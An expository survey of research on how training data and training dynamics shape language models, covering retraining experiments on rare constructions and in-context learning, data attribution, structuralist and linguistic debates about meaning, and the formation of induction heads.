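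To see whether real language models contain such estimates, Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Deep de Finetti*, used a standard program called latent Dirichlet allocation. It sorts the vocabulary of a collection into topics and describes each document as a mixture of them, perhaps 70% weather and 30% history. The researchers then trained probes to recover these mixtures from the models' activations. With 20 topics, they compared how often each probe got the main topic right:

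| Texts | Best trained model | Untrained GPT-2 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 88.5% | 58.1% | 5% |
| Newsgroup posts | 62.9% | 27.3% | 5% |

A probe can identify the main topic of a Wikipedia article more than half the time from the activations of the untrained model, whose weights are random. These activations still differ from word to word, so the probe can learn which words go with which topic. Only the gap of 30 to 36 points between the trained models and the untrained one is evidence of what the models learned from text.

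The probes also did better where the model was predicting the text well, even after the researchers controlled for position in the document and for how predictable the document was overall. This fits the theory that models need topic information to predict text. But a probe shows only that the information is present, and the model might not be using it. The topic mixtures treated as correct also came from another program, whose topics may not be the ones a language model would distinguish.

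### Changing the text and training again

Researchers can test whether a feature of the training text causes a behaviour by changing that feature, training a new model and comparing it with the original.

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) used this method to study *in-context learning*, which is doing a task from examples in the prompt without any change to the weights. They hypothesised that language models learn to do this, even though nobody trains them to, because natural text is "bursty". For example, a surname may be very rare in general but appear ten times in one news story. A model can't learn much about such a name from the rest of its training text, so it predicts the story better if it can use the earlier mentions.

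The team tested this with pictures instead of text, because the statistics of pictures are easier to control. Each training sequence showed eight handwritten characters, each followed by its number label, and then a ninth character for the model to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorise the labels. But in bursty sequences, three of the first eight characters were the same as the ninth, so the model could also copy the label from earlier in the sequence. Another three all showed one other character, so choosing the most common label would not work.

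The test used characters that the model had never seen, with labels assigned at random for each sequence, so the model could find the right label only from earlier in the sequence. Models trained on a higher proportion of bursty sequences did better on this test and worse at recalling labels from training. Increasing the number of different characters from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer, had the same two effects. In-context learning appeared only when the data was bursty and included many rare characters. Giving a character several possible labels, as some words have several meanings, strengthened it further.

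Large language models can both remember facts and learn from a prompt. Chan and colleagues got both abilities in one model when a few characters were very common in its training data and most were rare. This worked best when the frequencies followed Zipf's law, by which the second most common item appears half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. Word frequencies in many languages roughly follow this law. Even then, the model remembered only the common characters.

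The result also depended on the model's architecture. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time, did not learn to use the context even with the same data and the same number of weights. Attention gives a transformer direct access to earlier items, and researchers have since linked in-context learning to attention heads called induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. It is reasonable to infer from this experiment that the same statistics produce in-context learning in models trained on text, but the experiment didn't test this.

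In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) altered the training text to study phrases like "a beautiful five days", which are odd because "a" normally can't go with a plural noun. They used BabyLM, a collection of 100 million words, which is about as much language as a person experiences. They removed the 2,448 sentences they found with this construction, about 0.02% of the total, and trained new models, repeating other sentences to keep the amount of training equal.

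Each test item compared a correct phrase with four faulty versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days". A model got the item right only if it rated the correct phrase above all four, which would happen 6.25% of the time by chance. Misra and Mahowald trained each model three times with different seeds and averaged the results:

| What the training text contained | Accuracy on phrases like "a beautiful five days" |
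|---|---|
| The original sentences | About 70% |
| No such sentences | 47% |
| "Five beautiful a days" in place of each one | About 43% |

Simple models that predict a word from the one or three words before it scored 0%, even when trained on the original text. Examples of the construction clearly helped the transformers, but they learned a good deal about it without any. The models in the last row did better on the real construction, which was missing from their training text, than on the scrambled order they were trained on, where they scored only 37%.

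Misra and Mahowald suspected the models were learning from related phrases. "A few days" also puts "a" before a plural noun, and "five miles is a long way" treats a plural as a single amount. When they removed these phrases along with the construction, the models gave the test phrases a 36.5% lower probability on average. Removing a much larger number of unrelated sentences had less effect. Removing phrases like "the beautiful five days" made almost no difference, even though they seem just as relevant. Without the experiment, it would have been easy to invent a convincing story about how those phrases helped.

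The search may have missed some examples. In a hand-checked sample, it found 17 of 18. To test whether missed examples could explain the result, the researchers replaced 300 of the 2,448 sentences with a scrambled version and trained models on the mixture. These models hardly differed from the originals, so a few hundred missed examples seem unlikely to explain it.

Julie Kallini and colleagues used the same method in 2024 to test a claim by Chomsky and others that language models can learn "impossible" languages, which no human could learn, as easily as real ones. They made such languages by altering English, for example by shuffling its words or adding rules that depend on counting word positions, and reported that small GPT-2 models learned them less well than English. Some patterns are therefore easier than others for a transformer to learn, and a model's behaviour depends on this as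 well as on what its training text contains.

### Rules or remembered examples

Misra and Mahowald's models could have learned an abstract rule about amounts, or they could have judged "a beautiful five days" by its resemblance to "a few days". Researchers from Oxford and the Allen Institute for AI compared these two kinds of explanation in a study of how models form nouns from adjectives. According to the University of Oxford's *Like humans, ChatGPT favours examples and ‘memories’*, they invented 200 adjectives and had GPT-J, an open model from 2021, choose between the endings "-ness" and "-ity". They compared its choices with people's and with the predictions of two established cognitive models, one that applies rules and one that looks for similar stored words.

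GPT-J behaved more like the model based on similarity. It turned the invented word "friquish" into "friquishness", which resembles "selfishness". This example alone can't distinguish the two accounts, because a rule that adjectives in "-ish" take "-ness" would produce the same word. An invented word like "cormasive" is more informative. Real adjectives in "-ive" can take "-ity" or "-ness", as in "sensitivity" and "effectiveness", so a simple rule based on "-ive" can't predict which one is used, but resemblance to particular words might.

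The researchers also tested GPT-J on nearly 50,000 real adjectives, and its preferences closely followed how often the forms appeared in its training text. People seem to count each word once, as an entry in a mental dictionary, while GPT-J's choices reflected every occurrence. Suppose an invented adjective resembles ten words that take "-ness", each of which appears 100 times, and one word that takes "-ity" and appears 10,000 times. Counting each word once favours "-ness" by 10 to 1, but counting every occurrence favours "-ity" by 10,000 to 1,000.

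This study of outputs compares two particular theories. It gives good evidence against that rule-based model as an account of GPT-J's choices, but more detailed rules might fit those choices better. The university says that GPT-J behaved *as if* it had a memory trace of every example it had met. GPT-J has six billion weights and no separate store of examples, so similar words must affect its choices through weights shared with everything else it learned.

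### Which documents were responsible?

Retraining experiments usually test the effect of a whole class of sentences, while *data attribution* tries to trace a behaviour to individual training examples. For example, if a chatbot gives dangerous advice, its developer may want to find the documents it learned the advice from.

Biderman and colleagues point out that researchers often confuse two questions about a training document's effect on a model. The first is what would happen if they removed the document, shuffled the rest and trained again. The second is how much the document affected this particular model, given the seed and order of examples in its actual training run. The answers can differ because documents used late in training tend to affect a model more.

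Suppose that training on a certain document raises the probability of a dangerous answer by 10 percentage points if the document comes in the last tenth of training, and by 1 point if it comes earlier. Over many shuffled runs, the average effect is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1, or 1.9 points. But if the document came in the last tenth of the run that produced the developer's own model, its effect on that model was 10 points. A developer needs the average when choosing data for a future model, but explaining why the existing model gave the answer requires the figure for that run.

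Shared causes make both versions harder. If two documents contain the same false date, removing either one may change nothing, even though the model would not have learned the date if both were missing. The circle of months is an extreme case, since it remained after all the direct evidence was removed. The effect of one group of sentences can also depend on another. In Misra and Mahowald's experiment, removing related phrases did much more damage when the models had never seen the construction itself. A list that gives each document a separate share of the effect can't represent this dependence.

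Measuring the average effect of one document directly is also expensive, because it requires many training runs with the document and many without it. Doing this for millions of documents with a large model would cost too much. Researchers therefore use small models or estimate the effect of removing a document without retraining, and they need real retraining runs to check the estimates.

### From small models to commercial ones

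All the retraining experiments above used small models. Misra and Mahowald used 100 million words of training text, while the main phase of Olmo 3's pre-training used 5.5 trillion tokens. A larger collection would contain many more examples of any construction, making it harder to remove them all, and more related phrases from which a model could learn the construction anyway. The effect of removing 2,448 sentences from BabyLM therefore gives little idea of what an equivalent removal would do to a large model.

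For most commercial models, outsiders can't count the relevant sentences. GPT-2 XL scored 78% and Llama 2 scored 83% on Misra and Mahowald's test, but Misra and Mahowald had to score these models by a slightly different method because the word frequencies in the training text were not available. Post-training adds another difficulty, because during reinforcement learning a model learns from replies it has written itself, so there is no fixed collection of text to count.

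When researchers can't retrain a model, they often compare its performance with frequencies in public text. McCoy's team did this with ciphers, and the results fitted their prediction well. But patterns that are common online also tend to appear in more varied settings and with more explanations, so frequency, variety or explanation could be what improves performance. Misra and Mahowald separated frequency from variety by splitting their 2,448 sentences into two halves, one with a wider range of words in the construction than the other. Models trained on the varied half generally gave higher probabilities to new examples, even though both groups of models had seen the construction equally often.

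Biderman and colleagues cite an experiment in which the mix of simple and complex sentences in the training text determined whether models learned grammatical structure or a surface shortcut. But the text doesn't always determine which of the two a model learns, as the split among the 79 question-forming models showed.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from English. Biderman and colleagues note that English often makes up at least 90% of the training data in models whose developers describe that data, while researchers present their findings as facts about language models in general. Models trained in the same way seem to learn some languages more easily than others, so the findings may not apply to languages other than English. Misra and Mahowald's result depends on phrases like "a few days", and a model trained on a language without a similar construction would not have the same help.

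## Linguistic and literary structure as an object of study in its own right

Misra and Mahowald needed a linguist's sense of which phrases resemble "a beautiful five days" to decide which sentences to delete from BabyLM, and they used it to explain a model's behaviour. Some linguists, philosophers and literary scholars instead want to use such knowledge to study the system of language and text that, they argue, a trained model has learned. They think people who study language and literature should examine this system directly, whether or not it resembles a human mind.

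Linguists and literary scholars can study a model without using human performance as the standard. A linguist could ask which words the model treats as alike, and a literary scholar could ask which parts of a story it keeps when another part changes. A psychologist, by contrast, might ask whether the model passes a theory-of-mind test as well as a child does.

### Saussure's idea of value

The Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, whose lectures his colleagues published in 1916, argued that a word's *value* depends on the other words in the language. French *mouton* and English "sheep" can refer to the same animal, but they differ in value because English has a separate word for the meat, "mutton", while *mouton* covers both. If English lost the word "mutton", the value of "sheep" might change even though the animals stayed the same.

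In *Why Can Computers Understand Natural Language?*, Gastaldi (2021) finds this conception of language in word2vec, a program that learns word vectors from neighbouring words. Earlier neural networks often represented each word by its position in the vocabulary. If "house" was word 542 of three million, its vector had a 1 in position 542 and zeros everywhere else. Any two of these vectors have a dot product of zero, so "house" was no closer to "home" than to "Tuesday". Word2vec instead represents each word with about 300 numbers learned from context. Researchers had already noticed that word vectors trained for one task improved performance on others, which suggested that the vectors held general information about words.

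The individual numbers in a word2vec vector have no fixed meaning, because training depends only on the dot products between vectors. Suppose a word has the vector (2, 1) and a context word has (1, 3). Their dot product is 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5. A quarter turn changes the vectors to (−1, 2) and (−3, 1), and the dot product is still 5. If every vector turns in the same way, every dot product stays the same and the new vectors fit the text equally well. Training therefore determines how the vectors relate to each other, not where each one is. In *Computation and its Connotations*, a philosopher reviewing Weatherby's book on language models thought word2vec looked like the clearest vindication of Saussure that anyone had produced.

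Rotating a set of word vectors leaves the distances between them unchanged, but this doesn't seem enough to show that words have meaning only through their relations to other words. Turning a map also preserves the distances between towns, and nobody concludes that towns exist only through their relations to other towns. *Theoretical foundations and limits of word embeddings* (2021) distinguishes a weak and a strong reading of the distributional hypothesis. On the weak reading, a word's meaning, whatever that is, correlates with how people use the word. On the strong reading, the meaning *is* the pattern of use. Word2vec needs only the weak reading to work, so its success can't establish the strong one.

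Gastaldi argues mainly against the common view of language as an individual ability, located in the brain, to represent the world truly. He makes a good case that word vectors fit a different view, but a technique can work well without showing what language is to the people who speak it.

In *The Logic of Language*, Gastaldi and Pellissier (2019) draw more specific conclusions from word vectors, namely that grammar and meaning are parts of one continuum and that words are not the fundamental units of language. Language models read pieces smaller than words, but this alone is not a discovery about language, because their designers chose those pieces. *The calculus of language* (2021) proposes the more demanding programme of reconstructing grammatical structure from a collection of text with tools from mathematical logic. Linguists can check whether such a programme has failed by comparing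 the reconstructed grammar with the grammars they already have.

### Weatherby and the poetic function

Leif Weatherby, a professor of German at New York University, extends the structuralist reading to large language models in his book *Language Machines* (2025). In an interview with Robin Manley, he described the "remainder humanism" he wants to end as the habit of saying that "machines can do x, but we can do it better or more truly". Each time machines improve, the part left over for humans shrinks. He accuses the linguist Emily Bender of this habit for making the speaker's intention the essence of language, and Chomsky for treating language as thought rather than words. He also accuses people who expect superintelligence, because they start from the same contest between humans and machines.

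Weatherby prefers to begin with language as a whole system, in which referring to things is only one function. He takes a further idea from the linguist Roman Jakobson, who in 1960 distinguished six functions of language. The referential function concerns the world, while the *poetic function* concerns the message itself. In one of Jakobson's examples, a girl always speaks of "the horrible Harry". When asked why she doesn't call him dreadful, terrible or frightful, she can only answer that "horrible" fits him better. The adjectives mean much the same, and she has picked the one that sounds like "Harry". Normally a speaker selects each word for its meaning and then combines it with others. In the poetic function, the speaker also combines words according to their likeness.

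According to *Computation and its Connotations*, Weatherby thinks this function comes first in language models and reference second. A model takes in text and puts out text, and its attention heads relate each token to others in the same passage, so it produces words that fit other words. He suggests calling the models large *literary* machines.

This would explain why a model can imitate a style well and still get its facts wrong. But Kalai and his co-authors explain false statements as a result of the training objective, without any theory of poetry, so hallucinations don't favour Weatherby's account over theirs. Choosing words that fit the surrounding text can also produce true statements, since the words that best continue a reliable encyclopedia article are usually accurate.

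Weatherby proposes a *general poetics*, a study of how meaning arises in every kind of sign system, whether people or computers produce the signs. Researchers could use it to map the packages of words that carry an ideology, such as "vaxx" with "experts", "sheeple" and "masking". He told Manley that combining literary theory with cognitive and data science "might not work at all (which would be informative in itself)".

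One of Weatherby's arguments faces the problem of underdetermination. He says that neither readers nor software can reliably tell a model's writing from a person's, and he takes this as evidence that the models have captured language "along its most essential axis". Even if he is right about readers and software, quite different systems can produce similar texts, just as the two algorithms for clock arithmetic produce the same sums.

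Milička (2024), in *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models*, doubts that the models capture language at all. Milička argues that they model texts, rather than what Saussure called *langue*, the system that speakers share, or *parole*, their individual acts of speech. Texts mix the effects of language with the effects of everything else. "New York" is more common in text than "Dayton, Ohio" because more people live there, not because it is better English. The circle of months has a similar source, since "ski" appears with "December" partly because of the weather. Anyone who finds a structure in a model therefore has to work out whether it comes from the language, the world or the habits of people who write online.

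*Matthew Kirschenbaum reviews Language Machines* (2025) praises the book but notes that it seems to assume Indo-European languages when it discusses language in general, and that it leaves out aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage. The omission of aphasia is surprising because Jakobson himself used it as evidence that selecting words and combining them are separate abilities.

*Computation and its Connotations*, a philosopher's review, makes the deeper objection that Weatherby neglects inference. A parrot can learn to squawk "That's red!" at red things, but it doesn't know what "red" means, because it doesn't know that red things are coloured and not green. Words also have connotations. "Strange" and "queer" support much the same conclusions when people use them literally, but they lead a conversation in different directions. The reviewer thinks that language models learn implications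 and connotations together without distinguishing them, and speculates that training them to reason helps separate the two.

### Aurora, William the Lazy and XP-708-DQ

William Benzon, an independent scholar, has studied ChatGPT's stories with a structuralist method adapted from the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss. Lévi-Strauss compared hundreds of myths by starting with one, moving to a slightly different one and describing the change as a transformation. In each of the twelve experiments in his working paper, Benzon gave ChatGPT a story and asked for a new version with a different hero or villain. ChatGPT also changed other parts of the story to suit the new character, roughly in proportion to how much that character differed from the original.

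Some examples appear in a post on Benzon's blog, *Why Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Phenomenology* (2026), but he wrote only its opening paragraph. The rest is by Claude, after Benzon uploaded some of his observations and asked how they related to research on the inside of models. Claude's text gives this account of the retellings:

| New hero in place of Princess Aurora | What changed | What stayed fixed |
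|---|---|---|
| A prince | He defeats the dragon with a sword instead of a song | The rest of the plot |
| XP-708-DQ | The kingdom becomes a galaxy, the dragon an alien threat and the fight a negotiation | The hero meets a threat, confronts it and resolves it |
| "A colorless green idea" | ChatGPT declined to tell the story | Nothing to compare |

Benzon conjectures in the working paper that ChatGPT chooses each token from probability distributions nested at three levels: the whole story, the segments within it, and the sentences within each segment. Claude's text also has three levels, but they are characters and objects, chains of events, and abstract patterns such as the quest. The two claims differ because a segment is a stretch of text and a quest is a kind of plot.

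The experiments don't yet support either version well, partly because the prompts were worded differently. In the working paper's two sample prompts, Benzon asked for "the same story" about Prince William the Lazy, "keeping to the basic story", but only for "a similar story" about XP-708-DQ, which encouraged bigger changes whoever the hero was. The original story was also in the prompt, so ChatGPT could have copied the order of events without having a general plan for stories. Even the galaxy in the XP-708-DQ story has a simpler explanation. A name like that makes science fiction vocabulary more probable, and each such word makes the next more probable still.

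A better experiment would combine each hero with each wording and repeat every combination many times. Readers who didn't know the hypothesis could then record which events stayed in the story. If a robot still changed the story more than a prince did when the wording was the same, the difference would be due to the hero. To find out whether the model represents segments as such, researchers would also have to look for them in its activations, then change those activations and see whether the story changed in the expected place.

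### Stones and cathedrals

Benzon considers work on a model's internals essential but doubts that researchers can understand the whole by building up from its parts. In *Mechanistic interpretability is necessary, but not sufficient, for understanding how LLMs work* (2023), he compares the parts to the blocks, beams, hinges and coloured glass of a Gothic cathedral. Someone with a complete catalogue of these would still not know that flying buttresses supported the building. He borrows a second example from the psychologist Steven Pinker, in which a metal gadget in an antique shop makes no sense until the shopkeeper explains that it removes the stones from olives.

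The olive pitter is the stronger analogy, because having an idea of what a part is for does help people understand it. The cathedral analogy is less fair. Researchers who study circuits record how the parts connect and what happens when they change one, which is more like surveying the standing building than cataloguing a pile of stone. A surveyor who found that removing a buttress made the wall lean outwards would have a good idea of what the buttress was for.

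Benzon's argument supports studying outputs for patterns instead of scores, and using those patterns to suggest what to look for inside the model. Because his evidence consists entirely of outputs, his argument does not support the view that outputs matter less than mechanisms. He says it is too early to know whether his ideas about the mechanism are right.

### Can form alone yield meaning?

In 2020 Bender and another linguist, Alexander Koller, argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. They defined meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers use them to communicate. In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns and eventually takes the place of one of them. It manages small talk, but then the other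 islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus has never seen a bear or a stick, so it can't work out what would help.

Structuralists reply that this definition decides the matter in advance by tying meaning to intention and the outside world. Gastaldi (2026), in *Ce que les mathématiques peuvent apporter à la critique des LLMs*, quotes Kirschenbaum's complaint that a later paper by Bender and colleagues gives a "disarmingly linear" account of meaning and ignores decades of literary theory. But a simple account may still be correct, and a long debate about intention doesn't show that meaning can do without it. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) argues, against the structuralists, that a system able to represent patterns of language use may still be unable to extract meaning from them.

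The inferential view offers a partial reply. A blind biologist can understand the word "tiger" without being able to recognise one by sight, because she knows what follows from something's being a tiger. A model could learn many such connections from text. But *Computation and its Connotations*, which gives this example, also counts some links to the world as part of understanding, such as looking out of the window before saying that it is raining, or picking up an umbrella on hearing that it is. A model trained only on text can learn from descriptions of these acts but gets no practice in them.

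Much of the dispute is about which relation deserves to be called meaning, and no experiment can settle that. It is also about what a system can do after learning from text alone, which is a question of fact. Chatbots now give sensible answers to requests like the islander's, so the octopus thought experiment is a poor guide to what they will write. Those answers don't refute Bender and Koller's claim about understanding, for the same reason that good conversation didn't prove Block's machine intelligent. Today's chatbots are also poor test cases of learning from text alone, because many have learned from images and nearly all from people's judgements of their replies. A fair test would need a model trained only on text and a task both sides had agreed on in advance.

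### What language models can tell linguists

Chomsky objects that even a model that writes perfect English would not explain human language. His scepticism about statistics goes back to 1957, when he compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse order. Presumably neither had ever occurred in English, so he argued that a statistical model would have to reject both equally, although only the first is grammatical. In 2000 the computer scientist Fernando Pereira showed that a simple statistical model trained on newspapers gave the first about 200,000 times the probability of the second.

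Chomsky was right that probability and grammar are different. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" about 64 times the probability of "The ancient crustaceans expired", because the second sentence uses rarer words. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, therefore recommend comparing sentences that differ only in the point of grammar being tested. On pairs such as "The keys to the cabinet are" and "The keys to the cabinet is", GPT-2 gave the correct verb the higher probability every time after a plural subject and 79% of the time after a singular one. People choose correctly in about 85% of such sentences.

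Futrell and Mahowald want linguists to use language models without letting the models replace linguistic theory. They disagree both with critics who call the models irrelevant and with enthusiasts who think the models have made grammar obsolete. In their view, a grammatical subject is what Dennett called a *real pattern*, a description that makes something complicated easy to predict. For example, anyone who sees that 144 repeats in the decimal 5.8144144144... can give the millionth digit without doing long division. Similarly, an account of every weight that affects verb agreement might be accurate, but without the idea of a subject it would be far too long and specific to be useful. Futrell and Mahowald thus make Benzon's point about the cathedral without denying that the parts can reveal the plan.

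One form of Chomsky's objection is that neural networks are like the epicycles Ptolemy used to describe the planets. An astronomer can trace any path with enough circles upon circles, so a good fit reveals nothing about how planets really move. If networks can learn any pattern, the fact that they learn English is equally uninformative.

Futrell and Mahowald reply that networks learn some patterns much more easily than others. Many of the impossible languages that were hard for GPT-2 to learn in Kallini's experiments separated words that help to predict each other. Real languages tend to keep such words close together, as in "big brown box", and training on next-token prediction seems to make languages with this property easier to learn. Rules that depend on whether a count is odd or even are also hard for transformers to learn, because a small change to the weights destroys the rule. No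 known human language makes a word acceptable only if it contains an odd number of some sound.

This answers the comparison with epicycles but leaves much of Chomsky's objection unanswered. Two learners can share a preference for different reasons, and models still need vastly more text than a child hears. Futrell and Mahowald accept this, but they see no evidence that children learn so efficiently because of innate rules of grammar. They also find surprisingly little evidence that people cannot learn impossible languages. One of the most relevant studies tested one man with an exceptional gift for languages and four linguistics students.

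In *Language Models as Models of Language*, Millière (2024) thinks models could help settle such questions if researchers control what the models learn from. In an experiment that Futrell and Mahowald describe, Kabir Ahuja and colleagues did this for the two verb rules by training networks on English-like text in which every verb came directly after its subject. Agreeing with the subject therefore always gave the same answer as agreeing with the nearest noun. When tested on sentences like "The key to the cabinets is on the table", the networks preferred the verb that matched the subject, as people do. This shows that a learner can arrive at the human rule without any example that separates it from the alternative. It doesn't show that children learn the rule the same way. The outcome also may not be the same every time, since the 79 question-forming models split between two rules.

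### From interpretation to prediction

These experiments are good examples for a research programme to follow. Each tested a claim about language against a rival claim, in a situation where the two predicted different results. Chomsky's claim about impossible languages was strong enough to be tested this way, and it failed, at least for small models.

The structuralists have mostly explained results that engineers already had. Word2vec appeared in 2013, eight years before Gastaldi's article and twelve before Weatherby's book. Explaining a known success can be worthwhile, but it is easy to fit a theory to one. Grindrod (2026), in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, likewise starts with a finished design and derives from it a theory of how context affects word meaning. Testing whether the theory holds for people would require a new prediction about how they understand ambiguous words.

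Several claims in this literature are specific enough to test, even though their authors usually offer them as asides:

| Claim | A possible test |
|---|---|
| Networks trained on the same text from different starting weights reach similar relations between words (*Computation and its Connotations*) | Train many copies with different seeds and compare each word's nearest neighbours |
| Models favour present-day meanings of words (Weatherby, in his interview with Manley) | Have a model continue passages from different decades and check whether words drift towards modern senses |
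| Habits learned from stories will outlast faults caused by tokens (Milička) | Train similar models with different tokenisers and see which faults remain |
| Training for reasoning separates implication from connotation (*Computation and its Connotations*) | Compare models before and after such training on words with similar implications but different associations |

The first test is the easiest, but passing it would do little to support structuralism, because any method that reliably extracts information from text should give similar results twice, whatever the nature of meaning. Weatherby calls the second claim an intuition. Testing it properly would require knowing how much of the training text came from each period, because a preference for modern senses might only reflect how much more text people have produced since the internet.

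Milička's claim seems the most promising for literary scholars. He suggests that characters simulated by a model may behave as though the world followed the rules of fiction, with its clichés and typical plots. Researchers could test this by giving a model a factual situation and a fictional one with the same odds, such as a one-in-ten chance that a rescue succeeds, and counting how often the rescue succeeds across many continuations of each. If it succeeded far more than one time in ten even in the factual version, the model's forecasts would contain an error that literary scholars are well placed to explain.

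## Explaining behaviour by how it formed during training

Finding grammatical structure inside a trained model does not by itself show that the model uses it. In *Interpretability Creationism*, the computer scientist Naomi Saphra urges researchers to check how such a structure developed during training before they decide what it is for. By "creationism" she means studying only the final checkpoint and ignoring the model's earlier stages.

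She takes her alternatives from biology. A structure may be essential to what the model does. It may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, useful early in training but no longer. Or it may be a side effect that never had a function. The final checkpoint often doesn't show which it is.

Saphra explains in *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* that switching a structure off in the finished model to see what gets worse can overstate or understate the structure's importance. If other parts of the network have adjusted to a vestigial structure, removing it can damage the model even though the structure does nothing useful. And a structure that the model can now do without may have been a necessary step in learning, just as webbing for gliding may evolve before wings.

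In networks that classify images, some neurons respond strongly to only one class of picture, such as cats. Saphra says in an interview, Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, that networks performed better when researchers trained them in a way that stopped such neurons from forming. A neuron's strong response to cats therefore doesn't show that the network needs it to recognise them.

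The history of these neurons helps explain why. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selectivity in the early and middle layers rose sharply during the first few passes through the training data, fell over the next few, and then settled at a level that differed from layer to layer. The network also depended on these neurons much more during the early peak than later. The ones left at the end are probably remnants of that stage. Networks that never developed them performed better, which suggests that the young network could have learned without relying on them.

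### Patching a model or explaining it

Saphra also co-wrote Biderman and colleagues' position paper, "Don't Just 'Fix it in Post'", which makes a similar case about AI research as a whole. The title refers to film crews who leave mistakes for the editors to correct. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts like "CEO", the company secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. The pictures became more varied, but the model's associations stayed the same. Biderman and colleagues want researchers to ask why a model developed such an association and how training could have avoided it.

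They judge progress by three abilities, each harder than the last. The first is predicting a property of a model before training ends, and ideally before it starts. Developers can already predict the loss with *scaling laws*, formulas that estimate a model's final loss from its size and computing budget. The second is intervening when a run is going wrong, for example by changing the data when a model begins to memorise sensitive text.

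The third is designing training so that it reliably produces properties chosen in advance. Suppose a developer wants an image generator's pictures of each profession to include the same share of women as official labour statistics. Matching the share of women in the training pictures to the statistics is not enough, and according to Biderman and colleagues, no current training method produces this result.

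Many engineers would reply that AI has advanced enormously through large experiments, benchmarks and later fixes, without any such theory. Biderman and colleagues agree that it has, but argue that nobody can predict when a method found by trial and error will stop working, and that success at one scale is a poor guide to the next.

The examples partly support the engineers. The Wright brothers relied on tables of lift and drag that they had measured in a wind tunnel, and the full theory of flight came later. Scaling laws, the best current example of prediction, are largely curves fitted to past training runs. The paper acknowledges that someone could predict a property, or find a recipe that produces it, without understanding why. Studying training therefore has to yield something that curve fitting does not, such as correct predictions about situations unlike those already measured.

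### From single words to longer patterns

Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that, very early in training, a language model's predictions mostly reflect how common each word is. Soon afterwards they reflect which words tend to follow the previous word, and then which tend to follow the previous two. This holds for models of different sizes and architectures.

In the first stage of training, a model predicting each word of "My uncle drove me to a football match" gives "the" a high probability at every position, because "the" is common. Once it has learned pairs of words, it raises the probability of "match" after "football". It can't make much use of "drove me to", which makes "match" more likely than "shirt", until later in training.

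Frequency may be enough to explain this order. Knowing how common each word is helps a little with every prediction, while knowing a particular three-word sequence helps with only a few, so gradient descent can reduce the loss fastest by learning word frequencies first. Another possibility is that networks learn simple patterns first even when complex ones are just as common. Biderman and colleagues do not settle which explanation is right.

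The same trend appears in individual tokens. Barez and colleagues describe a study that followed one million tokens of held-out text through five pre-training runs. Models learned frequent tokens earlier, and the results for those tokens varied less between runs. Other studies suggest that models learn grammar early and quickly, learn facts more slowly, and remain weak at reasoning throughout pre-training. Unlike models, children learn words in an order that depends on how concrete and how long the words are, as well as how frequent.

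Knowing the order in which a model learned things can help researchers choose between explanations of the finished model. Words closely linked in the grammar of a sentence, such as "football" and "match", tend to have similar representations. This may be because the model represents grammar, or just because the words often occur together. Saphra points out that language models first learn about nearby words, and learn longer connections more easily when they can build them out of short, familiar phrases. This is what one would expect if models were learning grammatical structure, so the grammatical explanation becomes more credible, at least for some models.

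### How induction heads form

The best-known mechanism whose formation researchers have observed is the induction head, which completes repeated patterns. Suppose a model reads "fern lamp coin fern". Knowledge of English is little help in guessing the next word, but a model with induction heads will favour "lamp". It does this in three steps:

1. In an early layer, a *previous-token head* adds to each position a record of the token before it. The position of "lamp" now carries the information that "fern" came before it.
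2. In a later layer, the induction head takes the current token, "fern", and searches for an earlier position with the record "fern came before". It finds the position of "lamp".
3. The induction head copies "lamp" from that position and raises its probability as the next token.

The procedure works for any two tokens, even a pair that never occurred together in training. It normally needs at least two layers, because the induction head uses the output of the previous-token head.

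Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts text when it has more of it to go on:

in-context learning score = loss at token 500 − loss at token 50

A model that uses the extra text well has a lower loss at token 500 than at token 50, so its score is negative. In models with more than one layer, the score improved suddenly early in training, at the same time as induction heads formed. Barez and colleagues put this period at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. According to Kendiukhov's review, the gap between the two losses was below 0.15 before the change and about 0.4 after it. A gap of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, since e^0.4 is 1.49. The overall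 loss curve showed only a small bump.

Induction heads and in-context learning could appear together because they share a cause, so the team also changed the architecture to give each position information about the token before it. This allowed an induction head to work without a separate previous-token head. One-layer models then gained in-context learning that they otherwise never developed, and deeper models gained it earlier. This is good evidence that the circuit matters, although the change could also have helped other mechanisms that use the previous token.

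In small models, switching off the induction heads after training greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, Olsson and colleagues had mainly correlational evidence, and they described their case as "preliminary and indirect". *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models somewhat larger than the small ones, switching off all their induction heads while they predicted artificial sequences. Accuracy fell to chance in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. A model with 3 billion still did better than chance, but much worse than before. Switching off the same number of other, randomly chosen heads made little difference.

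Other research has found that some induction heads turn into "function vector heads" as training continues. These later heads account for most of a model's ability to learn a task from a few worked examples in the prompt. Olsson's score measures how much a longer text helps prediction in general, not this ability, so induction heads could explain most of that benefit and still contribute little to learning from worked examples in a finished model. Induction heads might also be needed for function vector heads to form, which an experiment on the finished model could miss.

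In-context learning can also disappear during training. In artificial tasks like Chan's experiments with handwritten characters, models may first learn to use the context and later come to rely on memorised labels, while the loss is still falling. The heads also don't always change as suddenly as the score improves. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which many heads gradually became more induction-like, but their combined contribution rose sharply.

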